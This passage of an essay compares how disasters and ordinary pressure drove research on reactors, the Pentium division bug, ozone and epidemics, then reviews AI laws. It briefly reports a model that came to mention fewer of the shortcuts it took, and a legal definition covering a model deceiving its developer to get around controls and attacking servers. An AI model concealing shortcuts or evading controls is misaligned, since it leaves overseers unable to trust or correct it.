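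A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had pointed to this danger in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. Using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how separate failures can combine, the team found that small leaks contributed more than large breaks to the chance of a core meltdown. In September 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that its research priorities did not adequately reflect such findings. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the leak in time.

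The Semiscale result led to hearings and a rule, but the Davis-Besse incident changed very little. One likely reason is that Semiscale undermined a calculation the AEC needed to license plants, so somebody had to respond. No licence depended on explaining why the Davis-Besse operators had misread their instruments.

After Three Mile Island, LOFT's researchers turned to small leaks. A review of past crises in the newsletter The Option Space describes reforms to operator training, emergency planning and control design. The industry also set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The accident released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, so it was a salient failure rather than a catastrophe. The earlier research had been useful, since the emergency cooling worked until the operators turned it down. But the industry did not study how people and machines could fail together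 until the accident made it do so.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a faster method of division. The chip computed each answer one base-4 digit at a time, using rough values of the divisor and the current remainder to look up each digit in a table. The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative ones let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high.

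Let r be the remainder divided by the divisor. After the chip chooses a digit q, the value for the next step is

new r = 4 × (r − q)

The largest value a string of these digits can represent is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, or about 2.67. So r must stay between −2.67 and 2.67. If r is 2.5, choosing the digit 2 gives a new r of 2, which is within the range. Choosing 0 gives a new r of 10, and no later digits can correct the mistake.

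Five cells in the Pentium's table contained 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy some entries. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. Shirriff argues that Intel's engineers generated the table using the wrong mathematical boundary. This explanation is more convincing than a copying error because the missing entries lie just where that boundary would put them.

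The chip reached the bad cells so rarely that only about one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong, and the error usually appeared in the ninth or tenth digit. Testers would have needed to run about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Intel's own staff found the fault in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong answers in calculations about prime numbers and told others. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. CNN covered the story in November, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost it $475 million.

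The bug did little harm. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and thinks Nicely was probably the only person to notice the bug in actual use. But anyone with a faulty Pentium could reproduce the error by typing in a known pair of numbers, and that may have mattered more to customers than how rarely they would encounter it.

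### From testing chips to proving them correct

The $475 million charge changed how Intel checked its designs. According to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), Intel's managers demanded that nothing similar happen again, and in 1996 the company began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit. This method, called formal verification, uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. *Floating-point verification*, which Harrison wrote at Intel, calls the charge a "salutary lesson". Harrison's slides, *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic*, list "We don't want another FDIV!" as one reason for the work, referring to the chip's division instruction.

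Intel's rival AMD did the same. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) proves that the division method on AMD's K5 processor gives exactly p/d, rounded in whichever way the user has chosen, for any p and nonzero d in the chip's number format. A program called ACL2 checked every step of the proof.

No test could establish this, because an operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2 to the power 160 possible inputs, or about 10 to the power 48. A proof covers them all because it treats p and d as unknowns, much as a proof in school algebra covers every value of x. But the result holds only if the proof's assumptions are true, and the K5 proof assumed that the chip's circuits for addition and multiplication worked. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, also report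 that special inputs such as infinity were left to exhaustive testing.

Proof soon caught errors that testing had missed. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* describes two design flaws in a later AMD processor, the K7, that went undetected through 80 million test cases. He found them when he tried to prove the design correct. The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* reports that more than 10,000 proofs uncovered over 100 errors. That was a small share of the 7,855 errors Intel found before making the first chips, but Bentley believes that no other check at that stage would have caught about 20 of the errors found by proof. Two of these could have led to another recall. Random inputs would have triggered one of the two about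 once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries.

By 2009 Intel trusted formal verification enough to replace most testing of one major processor component with it. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, reports that the component carries out more than 2,700 basic operations and that verifying it took about twenty person-years. Three errors still reached the first chips, fewer than for any other component.

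Most of this was better safety practice, but it added some understanding too. While checking an earlier proof, Harrison and colleagues noticed that one of its assumptions was stronger than necessary, which let them design more efficient division methods. The market gave Intel and AMD a reason to adopt and extend a science that universities had already started. The computer scientist Randal Bryant had published a key method for reasoning about circuits in 1986, and ACL2 grew out of a theorem prover that academics had been developing since the 1970s.

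### Why arithmetic can have a proof and most AI behaviour can't

Proof requires an exact statement of what the system is supposed to do. Arithmetic had one nine years before the Pentium bug. In 1985 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard under which a chip must return the result it would get by calculating the exact answer and then rounding it. For division, this means

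computed answer = round(p/d)

Every valid pair of inputs therefore has one correct output, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is acceptable.

No comparable equation defines what it means for an AI agent to stay within its authority. Whether it may delete a file depends on who owns the file, what the user meant and what will happen afterwards, and reasonable people may disagree. Writing a specification would not be enough, because someone would still have to prove that the network meets it. Stanovsky and colleagues pointed out that such a proof can be infeasible for a large network, even when the rule is as simple as starting a sentence with a capital letter.

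Developers can specify some requirements exactly, such as that an agent must not be able to reach the internet, then try to prove that the ordinary software around the model enforces them. This could be very valuable for safety, but it limits what the model can do without explaining why the model would try to reach the internet.

A precise specification also covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. Kaivola and colleagues missed three errors, one of them because their specification for an operation was incomplete. In another case, the component correctly followed its rules for communicating with the rest of the chip, but those rules gave the wrong result.

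In 2018, researchers disclosed a security flaw called Spectre, which exposed a much larger omission. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. An attacker can detect these traces by timing later operations and use them to work out secret data. McLellan writes that every modern processor had this problem and that it had been in plain view for 20 years. A chip could satisfy every proof about its arithmetic and still leak passwords, because the IEEE standard doesn't cover timing.

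### The ozone layer

The ozone case began with scientific curiosity. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, in air far from any factory. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which already funded his research, agreed in 1973 to let him look into it.

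Rowland and a young colleague, Mario Molina, could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that destroyed CFCs. The gases would therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Molina and Rowland showed what the chlorine would do next:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so Molina and Rowland had identified a serious danger before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

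The prediction was enough to bring about regulation. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and two years later the government banned CFCs in most aerosol cans. The Option Space says that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years after the theory appeared. That overlooks the aerosol ban, but it is fair for refrigerants, foams and many other uses, which continued.

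Meanwhile, as chemists refined their models, the Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. But in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors.

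The models had missed the hole because they left out the chemistry of the polar winter. The 1974 cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where the Antarctic ozone was disappearing. The models also assumed that most of the chlorine there was locked up in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which hardly react with each other as gases. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues, including Rowland, proposed that they react on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold:

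HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide can join, and sunlight breaks the pair apart, releasing the chlorine again. This second cycle does not need free oxygen atoms. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell.

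Governments acted before this result. They agreed on a framework to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, and signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the researchers announced the findings from the flights. The protocol at first required only cuts in CFCs, and later amendments required a phase-out. The Option Space puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances since 1990 at 98%. It gives much of the credit to groundwork by the United Nations and to substitutes from the chemical company DuPont. Such conditions may decide whether a crisis leads to a treaty.

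### What people had not imagined

Researchers study the dangers they can name, because funders, regulators and customers can hardly ask for work on a danger that nobody has thought of. Regulators had prepared for a large pipe break, but the accident began with a small leak. Attackers could learn secrets from the timing of arithmetic that chip makers had proved correct. Chemists found a hole in the ozone over Antarctica when they had expected a slow thinning around the world.

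The early research still helped when something unexpected happened. Chemists already knew that chlorine could destroy ozone, so they needed only about two years to explain the Antarctic hole. Reactor engineers could adapt their codes and the LOFT test reactor to study small leaks. Engineers investigating fractures in welded ships had no comparable research to build on, and fracture mechanics took far longer to develop. Research done before a disaster may therefore be worth funding even if it addresses the wrong failure, provided it gives people a theory they can extend.

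Ordinary pressure rarely worked alone, however. The AEC neglected LOFT until the Semiscale tests went wrong, and Intel turned to proof after a public embarrassment. Only the 1974 ozone paper was written without an alarming event to prompt it, and even in that case the ozone hole later gave chemists the evidence that their models were incomplete. None of these events killed anyone, which suggests that a small failure can be enough. That is encouraging for AI, though Davis-Besse is a warning against relying on it.

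AI developers already have many alarming results. In a training run that Google reported in October 2026, for example, a model came to mention a smaller share of the shortcuts it took. But for most developers, permission to continue doesn't depend on such results. A regulator could change that by copying the reactor rule. It could assume that an agent will misuse any access it has, limit that access accordingly, and relax the limit only when the developer can predict the agent's behaviour well enough to justify it. Developers would then lose money until they understood their systems.

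This might produce less understanding than it did for reactors. Engineers could learn about the large system from the small one because the same laws of mass and energy apply in a nine-inch core and a twelve-foot one. AI researchers have no comparable laws for an agent's conduct, and a developer might find it cheaper to accept the limits, or to lobby against them, than to look for such laws.

Such a rule also wouldn't reveal failures that its writers hadn't considered. British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and continued for nearly three decades without knowing how the record would be useful. Regulators and companies have little reason to pay for such open-ended observation, so it usually depends on public research funding.

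## What do systematic studies show about disasters, regulation and research?

Histories of single disasters are a biased sample. Historians write about the welded ships because a new science followed their failures, and they write far less about failures that changed nothing, such as the bridge at Hasselt. Suppose that 10 disasters in every 100 lead to new research, and that historians describe nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Half of the disasters they describe would then have led to new research, five times the true rate.

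A different bias hides the effects of ordinary pressure. If an insurer persuades a company to study a danger in time to prevent an accident, there is little to write about. So case histories probably overstate how much disasters accomplish and understate how much everyday prevention does.

Statistical studies avoid some of this by counting every event of a given kind, whatever its outcome. The best ones cover natural disasters, car exhaust, energy prices and epidemics. Most count inventions or papers, which are only rough signs of understanding.

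### How a disaster changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that moves an issue up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea, also defined such events as fairly rare, harmful to a particular place or group, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. Asbestos killed far more people than most accidents do, but it doesn't fit this definition because its victims fell ill one by one over decades.

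Birkland also found that the response to a disaster depends on who is ready to use it to push for change. After American earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that the timing of new policies depends on three "streams": people must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution, and the political mood must favour action. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly, and somebody has to push a proposal through it. The event that opens the window need not be harmful. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, although the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations.

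Kingdon's account may explain why disasters lead to rules more readily than to understanding. Politicians have little time, so they choose among measures that already exist, and they can't choose a theory that nobody has worked out. They can still fund research if someone has a plan ready, as the board that investigated the welded ships did when it recommended what became the Ship Structure Committee.

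### Chernobyl and the conditions for a treaty

A review of past crises, published in a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot: an existing institution that can draft the agreement, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use.

The explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 met all five. Fallout reached Scandinavia, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government admitted the accident. There was no doubt which country the fallout came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War were members. The Soviet leadership was under pressure from abroad and had begun a policy of greater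 openness.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on two binding conventions. One requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other covers emergency help. Neither requires anyone to explain why a reactor failed. The IAEA's safety advisers at first put most of the blame for Chernobyl on its operators, and they did not give more weight to flaws in the reactor's design until 1992. Governments therefore had new rules about six years before they had a good account of the cause.

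Other crises led to less international action than Chernobyl did. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The Three Mile Island accident, which harmed no other country, led to no treaty. Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, yet the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part. Governments also disagreed about where the virus came from, whereas nobody could dispute the source of Chernobyl's fallout.

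The five conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The review has four main cases (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19), chosen partly because people in AI governance often mention them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those. The review also judged the conditions after the outcome of each case was known. Since every case starts with a crisis, the comparison cannot show that a crisis is necessary, and governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without waiting for a disaster.

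### Patents after natural disasters

Economists have studied larger samples. *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2014) matches floods with patents for flood control, earthquakes with patents for quake-proof buildings, and droughts with patents for drought-resistant crops. *Climate Change Adaptation, Natural Hazard Mitigation, and Innovative Responses* (Miao, 2015) gives a fuller version of the study, covering up to 28 countries and about 25 years.

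Comparing damage directly with patents would be misleading, because a country that has already invented good flood defences suffers less damage in the next flood. The economists therefore used rainfall, storm counts and earthquake magnitudes, which inventions cannot affect, to isolate the part of the damage due to nature. They also compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide trends.

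Patenting rose after all three kinds of disaster. Each increase in the table is the sum of the yearly effects. The 31% for floods means that $1 billion of damage leads to extra patents equal to 31% of one normal year's total, spread over eight years. Multiplying that percentage by the average number of patents gives the number of extra inventions.

| Disaster | Countries | Relevant patents per country per year | Total increase per $1 billion of damage | Extra patents in an average country | Period |
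|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 19 | 3.3 | 31% | 1.0 | 8 years |
| Earthquake | 28 | 15.5 | 2.8% | 0.4 | 6 years |
| Drought | 21 | 4.2 | 39% | 1.6 | 6 years |

A billion-dollar flood produces about one additional patent. The Kobe earthquake of 1995 cost about $160 billion. By the same arithmetic, it would produce as many extra patents as normally appear in four and a half years.

The sample has a selection problem too, because it includes only countries with at least five patents in the relevant field. That leaves out 10 of the 15 countries that drought strikes most often, among them Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. Places where disasters led to no inventions are therefore missing, much as they are from the histories. The earthquake result may also depend heavily on Japan, which accounts for 86% of the patents for quake-proof buildings. The estimates are sensitive to the method. In an earlier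 working paper, also called *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2013), the effect of $1 billion of drought damage was about 20%, half the later figure.

Disasters abroad had much less influence. A country's flood-control patents rose by about 43% the year after floods killed 1,000 people there, but by about 10% if the floods killed that many elsewhere on the continent. For earthquakes and droughts, Miao found little sign that disasters in nearby countries mattered more than those in distant ones. Personal experience also seems to matter. In *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, Keding and Ritterrath (2025) found that French and German inventors produced 8.2% more green patents after a natural disaster personally affected them, while their output of other inventions did not change.

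Disasters can also damage the places where inventors work. Noy and Strobl (2022), in *Creatively Destructive Hurricanes*, followed patents in 3,084 American counties over nearly 120 years. Three years after an average damaging hurricane, local patents that mention hurricanes were about 7% higher, but the rise was brief. The total number of local patents fell, and 17 years after the storm it was 5.1% below what it would otherwise have been. For an average county, with about 25 patents a year and one hurricane patent every 20 years, the gain is about one three-hundredth of a patent a year and the loss is more than one patent a year.

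Noy and Strobl suggest that educated people moved away or that businesses became more cautious. If inventors moved, some of the lost inventions may have appeared elsewhere, so the country as a whole probably lost less than these counties did. By contrast, Hu, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster-mitigating and general innovative responses to climate disasters*, found that climate disasters in China led to more patents for reducing their harm. But their modern data cover only 2005 to 2013, which is too short to reveal a decline that takes decades.

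### Exhaust rules and energy prices

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in car exhaust by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Lee Iacocca and other car executives warned that the standards "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The law set limits on pollution but let companies decide how to meet them.

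Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, identified 2,098 successful patent applications for controlling car emissions between 1970 and 1998. Patenting increased significantly in the early 1970s, began to decline in the mid-1970s, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. It grew again as California and Congress demanded further cuts.

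To test whether the rules were responsible, they measured strictness by the cost of the equipment needed to comply. Meeting the 90% standard added about $746 to the cost of a car, and the first standards under a 1990 law added another $97. They found that stricter rules were associated with significantly more emission patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, after allowing for the general level of car patents, with a stronger link in the earlier period. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), also concludes that carmakers and their suppliers responded with more advanced technology.

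Companies tried several approaches at once. Honda and Chrysler redesigned their engines, while Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of catalytic converter, a device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. By the early 2000s, new cars emitted over 95% less of the three pollutants than cars without emission controls had.

The decline in the mid-1970s has two possible explanations. Carmakers had lobbied against the deadlines, and regulators and Congress postponed them several times, finally to 1980 and 1981. Inventors may have slowed down because the pressure had eased. But Lee and colleagues think the industry may already have developed the three-way catalyst, which treats all three pollutants, leaving less to invent.

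This is good evidence that a demanding rule can direct invention, though it comes from one industry and two waves of regulation. The measure of strictness, the cost of compliance, is also partly circular because it depends on what inventors have developed. Regulators could also measure success in grams of pollution per mile, and a rule that forced AI developers to understand their models would need a comparable measure of understanding.

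Prices can direct invention too, as they did for the Cornish engineers. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to show that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. The quality of existing knowledge also had a strong positive effect. Popp estimated this quality from citations, because a field whose earlier patents are often cited by later ones probably gives inventors more to build on. Ignoring the quality of knowledge makes the effect of prices look smaller than it is. The study doesn't cleanly separate ordinary pressure from crisis, however, because some of the largest price rises in the period came from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

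### Coronavirus research after SARS and MERS

Epidemics provide a more direct test of whether a highly visible failure leads to understanding, because research on viruses produces papers as well as patents. The respiratory disease SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries, killed 774, and then disappeared. Before SARS, doctors thought coronaviruses caused only mild infections in people, such as colds.

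Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus*, counted research articles with a coronavirus or one of its diseases in the title. There were fewer than 100 in every year before 2003, then 290 in 2003 and 679 in 2004, before the number fell sharply. It rose again after MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in 2012, peaked at 340 in 2016 and fell to 273 by 2018.

Science as a whole was growing, so coronaviruses' share of all articles is a better measure of attention than the number of articles. Coronavirus articles averaged 0.77 per 10,000 before SARS, then rose to 8.41 in 2004 and fell to 2.46 in 2016. Most of the increase had disappeared, but the number of coronavirus articles in 2018 was still nearly three times as high as in any year before SARS. A search of titles misses some relevant work, though probably not enough to create a rise and fall this large.

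Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire analysed over 35 million papers for *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* (2020) and found the same pattern for emerging viruses more generally. Research surged after an outbreak and dropped sharply once health authorities had contained it. Only a fairly small number of researchers, in a few countries, had worked on SARS and MERS. Kagan and colleagues also cite Head and others, who found that research funding for Ebola, Zika, influenza and coronaviruses was highest after an outbreak. HIV/AIDS, which has been killing people for decades, received the most funding.

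Continuing harm isn't always enough to sustain research. People were still catching MERS in 2019, by which time it had killed 912 people, but the number of papers on it was already falling. More than three-quarters of the cases were in Saudi Arabia, far from the countries that publish the most research.

The short surge after SARS still produced real understanding. In 2003, laboratories identified the virus, sequenced its genome and found ACE2, the protein on human cells that the virus uses to enter them. Two years later, researchers traced SARS-like viruses to bats. The virus that causes Covid-19 enters cells through the same protein, so scientists in 2020 could build on this work. Progress was quick in 2003 because virology already had the methods, laboratories and trained people.

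The response to Covid-19 was far larger. According to *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer*, scientists published 50 times as many coronavirus articles in the first eight months of 2020 as in the whole of 2019. Klingelhöfer and colleagues thought some of this work was excessive, arbitrary and scientifically unsound, which is a reason not to treat the number of papers as a measure of knowledge.

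### What patents and papers fail to measure

A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but the inventor doesn't have to know why it works. A breeder can develop a drought-resistant crop by planting seeds from the plants that survived dry years, without knowing which genes helped them. An invention can also help people avoid a danger without adding to what they know about it, as better video calls did with Covid-19. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* reports that the share of American patent applications concerning remote work jumped after the pandemic began.

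Inventors can solve a technical problem without adding much to science. Grover, in *Knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, found that inventions for reducing pollution came more from adapting existing knowledge than from general advances in environmental technology. A few inventions for controlling car pollution greatly influenced later technology, but most had very little influence, a difference that patent counts don't measure.

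Patent counts can also miss major advances in understanding. Nobody can patent a law of nature or a mathematical formula, so the counts would leave out Irwin's stress intensity factor, Molina and Rowland's discovery about ozone, and any explanation of why neural networks generalise. They also miss inventions that companies keep secret, and AI developers have strong commercial reasons for secrecy.

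Counting papers is better for this purpose, but it gives a paper that describes one more patient the same weight as the paper that identified ACE2. Citation counts correct for this a little. Eight of the ten most cited coronavirus articles before Covid-19 were published in 2003, which suggests that much of the important work came early in the surge, though they may also owe some of their citations to being first.

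### What makes the response larger or longer

Disasters and regulation both lead to inventions aimed at a recognised problem, but the effect does not last long without renewed pressure. Patents rise for about five years after earthquakes and droughts, and for about seven after floods. Coronavirus papers peaked the year after SARS broke out. In the 1970s, patents for emission control were already falling about five years after Congress regulated emissions, and they recovered only when governments tightened the requirements.

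Regulation has one advantage over disasters in prompting research, because a regulator can choose when to act and tighten a standard before interest fades. Miao concludes that private inventors are unlikely to work on adapting to climate change until they have seen the damage, and suggests studying whether public funding could start the work sooner.

For quake-proof buildings, a 1% larger stock of earlier patents led to between 0.8% and 0.9% more new ones. For floods and droughts, there was no clear effect. Miao's explanation is that existing knowledge gives inventors something to build on but also makes people safer, which reduces the demand for further inventions. Countries with more patents for quake-proof buildings suffered fewer earthquake deaths, which is evidence that those inventions worked.

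None of these studies compares disasters with ordinary pressure using the same measure of understanding, so we can't tell from them which is the stronger driver. There is good evidence that regulation and prices lead to useful technology, but it shows little about whether anyone gained a deeper theory. The best evidence that a salient failure can lead to understanding comes from SARS, where researchers were extending a mature science. There is no mature science of neural networks yet. After an AI failure, most of the methods and trained people would have to come from the groups already studying interpretability and learning mechanics.

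## Do AI laws and public funding push developers to understand their systems?

The 1970 exhaust rules directed invention because they specified a quantity that carmakers had to reduce. The main AI laws instead specify documents, tests and reporting deadlines. None of them requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to explain why their models behave as they do. European law has given people a claim to explanations of automated decisions since 2018, but researchers found ways to provide such explanations without understanding the system. Public research funding is aimed more directly at understanding, but the sums are small.

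### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement role a year later, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. An annex lists its contents, including "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Parameters are the model's weights, and nobody can state what each of several hundred billion weights is for, so developers will presumably say that this item doesn't apply.

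Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, because the Act presumes that these models pose a "systemic risk". They must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. Even the reporting duty is unclear, because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, the Act defines a serious incident for complete AI systems but not for the models inside them.

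A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. This is close to requiring a prediction about untested cases. The code also mentions techniques that offer "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as a possible safeguard, though no one can yet give such a guarantee for a large language model's general behaviour. But a developer can comply by using benchmarks, simulations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the code allows for deeper understanding but does not require it.

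The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". This rule was due to apply in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that without these standards, companies could not be sure how to show that they complied.

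Standards bodies missed the deadline even though they were mostly writing procedures for documentation, data and testing, which need no new theory of neural networks. The delay is a bad sign for any law that would demand more than such procedures.

### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A developer could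 meet this duty by reporting that a model scored below a danger threshold, without knowing why it got that score.

New York and Illinois followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended (Assembly text), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million. According to its preamble, the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice. So the law mainly makes existing practice compulsory, unlike the 1970 exhaust limits.

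The law requires developers to say little about what causes incidents. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to investigate.

The definition is also narrow. If a model attacked another company's servers but injured no one and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the attack would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, the state's annual report will give anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, along with anything else the responsible state office considers relevant to safety. Outside researchers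 could not trace causes from aggregated figures alone. The office may also require more information after incidents, and could ask about their causes.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a first step that builds the evidence for later regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance, and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Brookings' argument is reasonable, since records of fractured ships came before a theory of fracture, but records help much less if nobody has to look for causes.

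Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits by independent firms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audits begin in 2028 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its own framework. But auditors need a standard to judge a company against, and inspections under the steamboat law of 1838 achieved little because the law gave inspectors no criteria.

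### An unpublished federal framework

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, calls for classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing".

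Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. The events support that description, regardless of the order's wording.

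The government has therefore shown that it can hold back a model until it is satisfied, but outsiders don't know what would satisfy it. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that even the range of models it covers was unclear. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September.

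Secrecy about the criteria weakens any effect on research. The temperature limit in the 1974 reactor rule was public, so engineers in universities and national laboratories knew what they had to show. The only known criterion for AI models is cyber capability, which evaluators can measure without explaining how the models work.

| Rule | Main duties start | What developers provide | Nearest thing to an explanation |
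|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Documentation, evaluations, incident reports | Relevance of parameters, "as applicable" |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation, testing, risk management | Enough transparency to interpret outputs |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Summaries of risk assessments |
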